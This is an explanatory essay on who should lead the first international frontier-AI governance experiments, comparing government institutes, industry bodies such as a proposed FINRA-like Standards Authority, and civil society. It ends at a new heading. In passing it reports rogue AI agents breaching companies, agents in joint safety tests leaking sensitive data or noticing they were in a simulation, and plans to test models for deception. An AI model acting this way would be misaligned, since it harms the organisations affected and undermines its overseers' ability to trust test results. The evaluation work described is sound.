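# Who should run the first international AI governance experiments: governments, industry or civil society

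## What an international AI governance experiment is, and what it means to run one

An international AI governance experiment is a rule, test or institution that people in several countries try out on a limited scale, intending to review the results before they extend, change or drop it. The experiments now in dispute concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A few firms in a few countries develop these models, but people use them almost everywhere, so no single country's laws cover everyone involved.

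By late 2026 several groups were trying to start such arrangements but disagreed about who should lead them. Governments lead the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, industry leads the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and charities lead the Dumfries House Principles. The Paris Call is a joint effort of governments, companies and civil society. Civil society here means charities, campaign groups, universities, professional bodies and independent research organisations.

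Trials of international AI governance have already begun, but little about them is settled, so the "first" experiments now means the first arrangements that somebody builds out with staff, money, a stable membership and some power over the people who join. After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments on several continents founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The same year, leading developers set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group in which Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, sees the belief that companies are best placed to lead. A United Nations scientific panel on AI met for the first time in July 2026. But Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, notes that within two years of Bletchley both Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and that the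 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. He describes the international response as a whole as "overwhelmingly non-binding".

### Neither a declaration nor a treaty

In a declaration, governments or companies only announce an aim. The Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024, is mostly a declaration. States committed to bringing their digital laws into line with international law but, as Chesterman points out, they merely "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. If the companies carry on as before, nobody learns much, because nobody set up a trial. But the Compact also created the UN scientific panel, which states could treat as an experiment if they were willing to judge its work and change it.

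In a treaty, by contrast, states bind themselves in law, usually after settling what the problem is. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes the standard version: leading states think they understand a problem, define it in advance, and hand it to an international organisation to solve under specific rules. The paper's classic example is the Bretton Woods monetary system, which had clear rules for exchange rates. This approach requires a problem that doesn't keep changing.

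When generative AI took off in late 2022, Schiff writes, it largely blindsided the people who had spent years on the European Union's AI Act, and they had to rework their approach in a hurry. Now that the Act is in force, he expects major updates to be harder. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge. Rules are easy to change early on, when nobody knows the technology's effects, but hard to change by the time those effects are clear. An experiment is an attempt to learn some of those effects while the rules are still easy to change.

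Most experiments start informally because informal bodies are easier to set up. In *Low-Cost Institutions*, Kenneth Abbott and Benjamin Faude describe a class of international bodies that rest on non-binding understandings, have simpler procedures than treaty organisations, and admit officials and private groups as well as states. These bodies can adopt only non-binding standards, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to restrain an unwilling company.

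Most practical experience with governance experiments is national or local. De Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2023) survey the usual forms in *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies*. In a regulatory sandbox, firms try a product under a regulator's supervision. A testbed is a site where developers, officials and others try out a technology together. In policy prototyping, participants test a draft rule before anyone enacts it, and a sunset clause makes a law lapse unless legislators renew it. Their six cases include sandboxes in Malta and Colombia, drone rules in Rwanda and a testbed in Melbourne. They found that sandboxes tended to concentrate on compliance with existing law, and that testbeds were hard to extend beyond one locality. Meta, which has a stake in how regulators treat AI, produced the report through its Open Loop programme with the think tank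 Demos Helsinki. An international experiment faces the same problem of scale, and there is no legislature above the participants to enact a rule that works.

### The experimentalist cycle

The legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin drew heavily on practice in the European Union to develop the fullest theory of how such trials should work, which they call experimentalist governance. Its core, in a definition that de Andrade and colleagues quote, is "provisional goal-setting and revision based on learning from comparison of alternative approaches".

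The cycle begins with a broad goal and a rough way of measuring progress towards it. Suppose ten countries agree that no developer should release a model that would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each country or company then has wide freedom to choose its own method. One might require tests by a public institute, another might hire an outside evaluator, and a third might restrict who can use the model. In return for that freedom, each must report what happened and submit to review by peers who tried something else. Comparing the results might show, for example, that the tests missed a danger that the restrictions caught. The participants then revise the goal, the measures and the procedures in light of the comparison, and the cycle starts again.

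The third step matters most. Without comparable reports, local freedom just means that everyone does as they please, and there is no evidence to guide the revision.

An experiment of this kind need not be voluntary. Whatever its legal form, it differs from a permanent settlement because its parties commit to revisiting it. De Búrca and two colleagues, including Sabel, extended the theory to world politics, and they count the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a binding treaty, among their examples. The Protocol's parties built in regular scientific and technical reviews, and repeatedly tightened the controls as new evidence and substitutes became available.

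According to de Búrca and colleagues, experimentalist governance tends to appear where governments cannot write and enforce comprehensive rules, where civil society is active, and where the issue does not involve "fundamental disagreements or high politics". Frontier AI fits the first two conditions well enough, but the third is doubtful. The US restricts exports of advanced chips, and in early 2026 its Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic quarrelled in public over military uses of Anthropic's model Claude. On this theory, an experiment in testing for a particular hazard has better prospects than one in deciding who may build what. The theory's proponents also present the cycle as an ideal type that real institutions only approximate, and say that in some cases it may be too early to tell whether it is working.

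### What it means to lead

Leading or running an experiment means having the final say over who takes part, what the rules are and how the results are judged. Three kinds of body divide this authority differently. In a multilateral body, only states have the final vote. In a multistakeholder body, governments, companies and civil society each have a formal role. In a self-regulatory organisation, an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members, with or without a public supervisor.

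Who takes part in an experiment is a poor guide to which of these types it is. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many non-state groups take part in current AI diplomacy, and the hierarchy can look blurred, but states still have the decisive say in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out commitments. For example, a summit attended by twenty chief executives is still multilateral if only ministers can adopt the text.

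Political scientists draw finer distinctions with the "governance triangle", which Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal introduced in *The Governance Triangle* (2009). Its corners are states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and each scheme is a point closer to whichever group has the larger share in governing it. A companion article, *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2010), places dozens of labour, environmental and human rights schemes on the triangle. Germany's Blue Angel eco-label is near the state corner. Responsible Care, which the chemical industry started after the Bhopal disaster, is near the firm corner, and Rugmark, a label against child labour in carpet-making, is near the NGO corner. The Forest Stewardship Council lies between firms and NGOs, and the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds is in the middle, where all three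 share control.

The map leaves out ordinary treaties because they apply to firms only through national law. It also shows only one point in time, and whoever starts an experiment may not be the one running it later. For example, the United Nations Environment Programme helped found the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets standards for company reports on social and environmental matters, but firms and NGOs then took over most of the governing.

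Abbott and Snidal also divide rule-making into five stages: agenda-setting, negotiation, implementation, monitoring and enforcement. For frontier AI, agenda-setting means getting a particular danger considered. Negotiation is where the parties decide what developers must do about it, and implementation is where developers change how they train, test or release models. Monitoring means checking whether they made those changes, and enforcement means imposing consequences on those that didn't. One group need not control all five stages. Companies could draft a testing standard, a public institute could run the tests, and national regulators could impose the fines. Saying that industry or government should lead is therefore incomplete without specifying the stage.

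### Four competencies

No group is good at everything these stages require. Abbott and Snidal name four competencies. Independence is distance from the regulated firms. Representativeness is how well a body speaks for the people its rules affect. Expertise includes knowledge of the business, the technology and the values at stake. Operational capacity is the staff, money and organisation to put rules into practice. The table gives their reasoning about each actor working alone across borders. These are theoretical expectations, not findings about AI.

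| Actor | Independence | Representativeness | Expertise | Operational capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Weaker where they pursue national interests | Speak for their own publics, not the world's | Limited knowledge of business practice | Strong at home, reduced abroad |
| Firms | Lacking | Narrow: economic interests | Unmatched on the business | Strong |
| NGOs | Substantial | Varies widely, and critics often challenge it | Strong on values, weak on business | Good at mobilising opinion, short of money and managers |

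Abbott and Snidal think international organisations do better than single states on many of these counts but have little regulatory authority and few resources. Combining the actors is the obvious remedy and should produce the best-equipped bodies, but the centre of the triangle, where those bodies would sit, was nearly empty when the two scholars drew their map. They attribute this to the difficulty of bargaining among groups that distrust one another. Some of the few three-way schemes they found were temporary or weak.

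The table may not apply fully to AI, because it is based mostly on schemes for goods such as clothing, timber and coffee. Some of its entries probably understate an actor's advantages. Frontier developers have a greater information advantage over outsiders than a shirt manufacturer has over a factory inspector; Schiff lists trade secrets, details of data and model architecture, and the ability to outbid others for talent. Chesterman adds that firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. But states control markets and strategic inputs such as chips, which gives a few governments more power over AI firms than most governments had over clothing brands. The "NGO" row describes campaign groups better than research organisations with many machine-learning specialists.

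Abbott and Snidal regard private schemes as a good laboratory for regulation because they are cheap to start. Having several at once also offers some protection against capture, in which a rule-making body comes to favour the interests of those it is meant to govern. If one body becomes lax, its rivals will publicise it. But firms can also join whichever scheme has the weakest requirements. A worse problem, by the standard of Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle, is that no central body compares the results and spreads what worked. Abbott and Snidal want states and international organisations to fill that gap by convening, funding and endorsing private schemes, an approach they call orchestration. A government that does this can influence an experiment a great deal without leading it.

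### The five points in dispute

The choice of leader turns on five questions of fact, and the theory settles none of them.

Whoever judges an experiment needs access to the developers' models, preferably before release. Chesterman reports that by mid-2026 the US government had arranged to examine frontier models before release, but the arrangement was voluntary and the benchmarking process was classified. If only governments and developers have access, a charity may write excellent rules but have no way to tell whether anyone follows them.

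Abbott and Snidal expect industry self-regulation to be shallow and hard for outsiders to inspect, because firms resist rules that threaten profit. Supporters of industry leadership can reply that companies behave better when they believe governments will legislate if private rules fail. The dispute is over how often the threat of legislation has been enough.

Shared leadership depends on whether mixed bodies can make effective rules. Bringing all four competencies together achieves little if the members cannot agree, or if they agree only on wording that requires no one to give anything up.

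It also matters which countries take part. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that a hundred or more countries had joined none. A leader that can bring in China, or the many states outside those initiatives, has an advantage that may outweigh its other weaknesses.

The last question is whether early arrangements will endure. If the first body to be fully developed becomes the template for later ones, choosing the wrong leader would be a serious mistake, and it would be worth waiting for a better one. It makes more sense to let whoever can start soonest go ahead if early bodies are easy to replace. The short history of AI governance offers some support for both views. Governments renamed and redirected their safety institutes within two years, while the EU's AI Act looks hard to reopen.

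## The case for governments in the lead

A government can order a developer to hand over a model for testing, fine it for refusing and ban the sale of a product that fails. A company has that kind of authority only over itself, and a charity can only ask developers to cooperate. People who want governments to run the first experiments worry that if firms can withdraw whenever the results embarrass them, an experiment will mostly collect results from the firms that behave well. They can hold this view without believing that officials understand AI better than engineers do.

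Access to secret intelligence is another reason to put governments in charge. People designing tests for dangerous capabilities would like to know what real attackers are trying to do and what they lack. Intelligence agencies know some of this, but they can't lawfully tell most companies or campaign groups.

States can also bind one another by treaty, which matters because AI crosses borders easily. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned that national regulation may be ineffective even inside the country that adopts it, since people there can use foreign models and be harmed by accidents that start abroad. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an intergovernmental commission to assess the risks. They thought either an intergovernmental or a multistakeholder body might work for setting standards.

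Another argument for government leadership is that voters can remove a government whose AI policy they dislike, but they don't elect chief executives or the boards of foundations. This is persuasive within a democracy but weaker across borders, because Kenyans can't vote in American elections and many governments don't hold free ones. Developing countries tend to appeal to the equality of states instead. The G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, insisted that states lead the talks on the Global Digital Compact and that all states take part equally. A poor country with no AI company and few large charities has few other ways to be heard.

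In practice, states already control who takes part in international AI negotiations. Michal Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds that they consult other groups early and then decide when to let them in. When the Council of Europe drafted its AI convention, companies and civil society helped with the preparatory work, but governments excluded observers from the most sensitive negotiations at the request of the United States. Having this power doesn't mean states use it well. The paper also describes how the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 states and the European Union launched in 2020, grew to 29 members but struggled with an unclear mandate, an uncertain budget and the dominance of France and Canada. In 2024 it became more closely integrated with the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

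### Chips as leverage

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) set out a detailed plan for using state powers, beginning with national law. Governments would give extra scrutiny to any training run above a threshold of computing power, which he put at 10²⁶ calculations and expected to rise. At first, developers would only have to notify the government. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before starting. Inspectors would audit large data centres, and a regulator could block the release of a model that failed independent tests.

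An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. A Secure Chips Agreement would support it by allowing only states with a certified regime to import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together.

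The chip agreement is meant to give states a reason to join. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A few governments could therefore withhold something that every serious developer needs. But the plan assumes that frontier AI will keep requiring enormous concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the plan much less attractive. A country that learns to make its own advanced chips would also have less reason to sign.

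The United States has more of this leverage than anyone but has so far been reluctant to compel. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House made its tests voluntary, even though it completed the testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

### What the summits left behind

The best-known multilateral effort is a series of summits. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 participants, including the United States, China, India and the European Union, endorsed a declaration warning of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced models. The summit also led to a series of scientific reports under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Seoul in May 2024, leaders and ministers issued declarations, companies made separate voluntary promises, and several governments agreed to link their safety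 institutes. In Paris in February 2025, more than 60 countries backed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

The 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was mainly a working meeting for the safety institutes. They planned to compare lessons there and settle their priorities for guidance that they published in July.

None of the declarations is binding, and the emphasis has shifted with each host government. The institutes have been more durable, and their joint tests are the clearest governance experiment that governments have run on frontier AI.

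### The institutes' joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The table lists the network's three joint exercises and a later one by two of its members.

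| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14, in the US tests only |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | 10 |
| Third, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea | Two unnamed agents | 156 tasks per language | 9 |
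| Third, July 2025: hacking | UK, EU, Australia | Two unnamed open models | Two public sets of hacking challenges | Not compared |
| Korea–Singapore, January 2026 | Korea, Singapore | Three unnamed agents | 11 workplace and personal scenarios | Not compared |

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, describes a pilot that used tests the institutes knew were too easy, because they wanted to learn how to test together. On the mathematics problems, the same model scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The three teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to the way their software extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Once they had aligned these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

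The teams' scores on the reading test differed, and debugging could not close the gap. The American team, which told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, got a score of 82.7. Singapore got 77.5 and Britain 73.3 with simpler prompts. If a regulation had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80, this model would have needed them under the American result but not under the other two. The institutes discussed reporting a range of scores across different prompts and registering their methods before future tests.

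The institutes' second exercise tested safeguards in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Native speakers at the other institutes then checked the responses against the verdicts of another AI model acting as judge.

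Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. The judge was also less reliable than the institutes wanted. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones, often because it approved an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't work because the copyright had expired in Canada. During the exercise, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for responses that fitted neither verdict.

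The institutes made larger changes for the third exercise, which covered AI agents (systems that plan and use software tools to finish a task). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes used two AI judges instead of one, kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid swaying the human reviewers, and asked reviewers to record problems such as invented details. The better agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the other in about 23%. France noticed that the judges' instructions asked them to classify tasks whose type the testers already knew, and wrote alternative instructions. Korea varied the randomness of a model's output and found no significant effect on safety.

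Britain led the hacking tests, in which each institute changed a different setting. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, doubling the text an agent could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. Agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their ability. The institutes concluded that testers should read transcripts and check that every task is solvable.

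The data in the third exercise included addresses like bob@example.com, and some agents recognised that they were in a simulation. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the more realistic tests that Korea and Singapore ran next. They gave agents ordinary jobs, such as handling refunds or welcoming new employees, and checked for leaks of sensitive data. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every scenario ten times per model, for 660 runs in all. The best agent did everything correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs but only 8% of Korea's. Singapore AISI attributed the difference to the set-up and to the software around the models.

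This time the two institutes left the differences in place. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) treat them as a way to see the same problem under different conditions. Both institutes ranked the three agents in the same order, which suggests that such tests can already compare models, though a fixed international pass mark would be premature. This conclusion is tentative because there were only three agents and they differed greatly in ability. The institutes also expanded their list of risks from three types of leak to five. After reading the failures, they added taking more data than the task requires and opening systems unrelated to the task.

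In July 2026 the whole network published its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises outside evaluators to state what they are measuring before they start, record each change to a test and check AI judges against human ones. It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, or the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promised further guidance, especially on agents, but announced no fourth network-wide test.

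This is close to the cycle that Sabel and Zeitlin describe. But the institutes didn't use the powers that are supposed to make governments special. Anybody could download the models they named, so a group of universities could have run many of the same tests. The exercises are good evidence that public institutes can pool staff and languages and learn from one another, but they provide little evidence about whether governments can get a reluctant company to give them access.

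### Slow agreement and scarce staff

Critics reply that governments will be too late. The network issued its first guidance twenty months after its first meeting. That guidance doesn't cover agents, the kind of system that had just broken into companies when the White House finished its framework. After the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed as unresolved whether a test should begin from a theory of how what it measures could cause harm. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing and of how the United States governs new risks.

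Staff are also scarce. In the second exercise, most languages had only a few reviewers. France's institute has since published advice to start with light tests when time, computing power, access and expertise are all limited, and to go deeper only if those tests reveal something.

Supporters of government leadership separate treaties from technical work. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that political agreement will stay difficult and slow, but that institutes can share methods and common ways of reporting incidents without waiting for it. The pilot supports this argument, since three governments planned, ran and corrected it within about two months. Governments can also fix some shortages by spending more. The head of South Korea's institute, Kim Myuhng-joo, told Yoo (2025) in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* that the institute expected a sharp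 increase in its 2026 budget. It planned to use the money to expand testing and to work more closely with groups such as the data company Scale AI. That would add capacity but also make the institute rely more on industry.

A small regulator might be enough if it had few firms to watch. Belfield thinks international governance could focus on the five to ten largest developers, only a few of which do frontier training runs, and then only once or twice a year. But he also says the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build. The reply about speed therefore works for joint testing, but much less well for the treaties that would give the tests legal force.

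### National advantage and secrecy

Even a quick, well-staffed government may put its own country first. Ho and colleagues feared that the geopolitical benefits of AI would discourage states from regulating it adequately. In February 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, announced that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for sound measurement (NIST, 2026). The United States helped lead the pilot but doesn't appear among the participants in the second and third exercises.

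Belfield's plan has the same problem. A chip agreement run by the countries that control the supply, alongside a frontier AI project led by the United States, might look to other countries like a way to preserve an American lead. He hopes that access to chips and the new agency's duty to spread the benefits of AI would persuade other states to join. But they would have to trust the certifying body not to refuse them for commercial or strategic reasons.

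The usual answer is that national interest can also lead states to cooperate. No government wants criminals to have a model that designs weapons, and each is safer if its neighbours test models properly. In a footnote, Ho and colleagues suggest that the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the major powers, although they expect monitoring across the deepest geopolitical divides to be very hard. Cooperation has survived some strain. Kim told Yoo that the network remained strong despite changes in American policy, and two months later the American institute hosted its meeting in San Diego. So far, though, members have mostly shared methods, which requires little sacrifice. A finding that one country's leading company should delay a product would test their cooperation much more.

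Secrecy also weakens the democratic argument, because voters can't judge a testing programme they aren't allowed to see. Canada's institute has proposed a compromise in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons. That would protect the tests and still let the public see the results. The institutes have disclosed less than this, and in every exercise since the pilot they have published scores without saying which model each score belongs to.

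## The case for industry in the lead

The companies that build frontier models have access to models nobody else can download, which the government institutes lacked in their joint tests. A developer can test a model while it is still in training and change it if the results are bad, while outsiders need permission. Each company grants access at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

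The companies also employ most of the people who know how to run the tests. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress doesn't authorize civil service salaries that high. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026) that existing government systems are suited neither to detecting the risks nor to judging whether the developers' safeguards are good enough. When somebody tries to use a model for a cyberattack, the first evidence is often in the developer's own logs.

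Industry can also move faster than governments. The institutes' network took twenty months to issue its first guidance, while the head of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded body that would revise its tests about every quarter. A developer can build a safeguard into a model once and apply it in every country where it sells access, and an agreement among three chief executives doesn't need to be ratified by any parliament.

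Companies may want common rules. A developer that spends two extra months on safety tests could lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but if all developers accept the same delay, none falls behind. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and knows the pressure at first hand, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom". Thomas expects members of an industry body to want its rules enforced, because every rule burdens some companies more than others and some member will always gain from seeing a rival inspected. Both arguments depend on the important rivals being members.

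### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading developers already have some practice working together. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and by March 2026 the Forum's *Membership* page also listed Amazon and Meta. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is a non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by a board of their representatives. It identifies good safety practices, supports research and shares information, mainly about chemical, biological, nuclear and serious cyber threats, and it does not lobby. For membership, the Forum counts a model as "frontier" if the model outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company slightly behind the leaders can still qualify.

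The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete experiment is an information-sharing agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the agreement covers flaws in models, threats from attackers and worrying new capabilities. If one company discovers a way of phrasing questions that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it can pass the wording to its competitors, who can try it on their own models and fix them before an attacker finds the same trick. A company would hesitate to publish this information, and a government might never see it.

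The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum has used them to write guidance on biological and cyber risks. The Forum planned to try sharing with outside developers next. But the update gives no figures and no example of a company preventing harm because another had warned it. Sharing is voluntary, so members can choose not to disclose embarrassing problems.

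### From a supervised regulator to a private one

In the summer of 2026, developers gained a practical reason to want stronger oversight. In June, Anthropic switched off two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a time after the US government placed export controls on the company. Officials also asked OpenAI for significant changes, which it made before releasing its next model. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies thought the government had overreacted. Officials later lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. To a company planning a release, a known test with a known deadline looked better than case-by-case intervention.

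On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a new American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

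The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would submit those models up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It could also look for signs of deception. At first developers would help the body write the tests, but the body would eventually need its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

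Submission would start as voluntary. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers. This is an experiment in Sabel and Zeitlin's sense, with a trial, frequent revision and a stricter stage to follow. But Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the trial had worked, so he leaves open who would be in charge of the experiment.

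Several of his competitors liked the idea, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. The plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about AI-assisted hacking and developers who wanted consistent treatment. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it, and officials hadn't settled how to fund the regulator, what it would test or exactly what the SEC would do.

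The plan then stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) mentions reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had advised Trump against the idea. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google,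 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan for the companies to go ahead "on their own, without government oversight" and launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed a new regulator, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. The planned body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how developers should keep promises they had already made. Its planners were considering several well-known people for senior posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but hadn't yet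 approached all of them.

They also disagreed about whether the body should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member of the institutes' network, already does some of this work, but part of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December 2026. Some of those involved still want legislation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for an AI law and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

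### What FINRA has that the new body lacks

FINRA is a private organization whose authority comes from the state. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that it writes rules for brokers, licenses people who work in the industry, monitors each day's trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, all funded by its members' fees. If its staff suspect that a firm has broken a rule, they can investigate and bring a case, and FINRA can then fine or expel the firm. Expulsion is a serious threat because most brokers can't practically do business without belonging (Cato Institute, 2026). A firm that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

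The SEC also reviews FINRA's rules, and Thomas notes that it can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Congress has used versions of this arrangement for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

Government control of this kind has grown over time. Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975 because self-regulation had left gaps, and the agency moved, in the Cato Institute's phrase, "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". Some critics think the result combines the worst of self-regulation and government control. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the outlet had argued a year earlier for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as opaque and unaccountable, but suggests that one might suit AI because ordinary federal rule-making is so slow. Nguyen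 and colleagues warn that even a board with a public majority can drift towards the industry as its public members acquire new conflicts of interest.

The table sets FINRA beside Hassabis's proposal and the Standards Authority as its planners conceived it in September 2026.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory in practice for most brokers | Voluntary review at first, then a condition of US deployment | Undecided, with no law to compel anyone |
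| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Rules | Binding on members, subject to SEC review | Tests and good practices; passing the tests later becomes compulsory | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Checking | Inspections and market monitoring | Tests with federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside tests and auditors; its own testing role undecided |
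| Discipline | Fines and expulsion, with appeals | No US deployment for a model that fails, once tests are compulsory | Not set out |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |

The planned body therefore copies the private part of FINRA's model but not the public part. Members could criticise or expel a developer that rejected a finding, but it could keep selling its models, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA generally can't keep trading. The body might gain some power indirectly. Thomas suggests that the US government could buy only from developers that follow approved standards, and large customers could do the same.

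A supervisor would matter even if every member behaved well. Thomas thinks the members of an unsupervised industry body would be best served by writing one acceptable set of rules and then stopping. He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the industry's response was inadequate. AI changes every few months, so rules that the body had no reason to revise would soon be out of date, and the speed that makes industry attractive would be wasted.

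Adding a supervisor creates a legal problem in the United States, which Morgan (2026) traces to the Constitution in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. American courts limit how far private groups can make binding law, and Thomas's answer is that a government agency must approve every rule. The Standards Authority avoids this problem because its rules would not be binding.

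### Money and its influence

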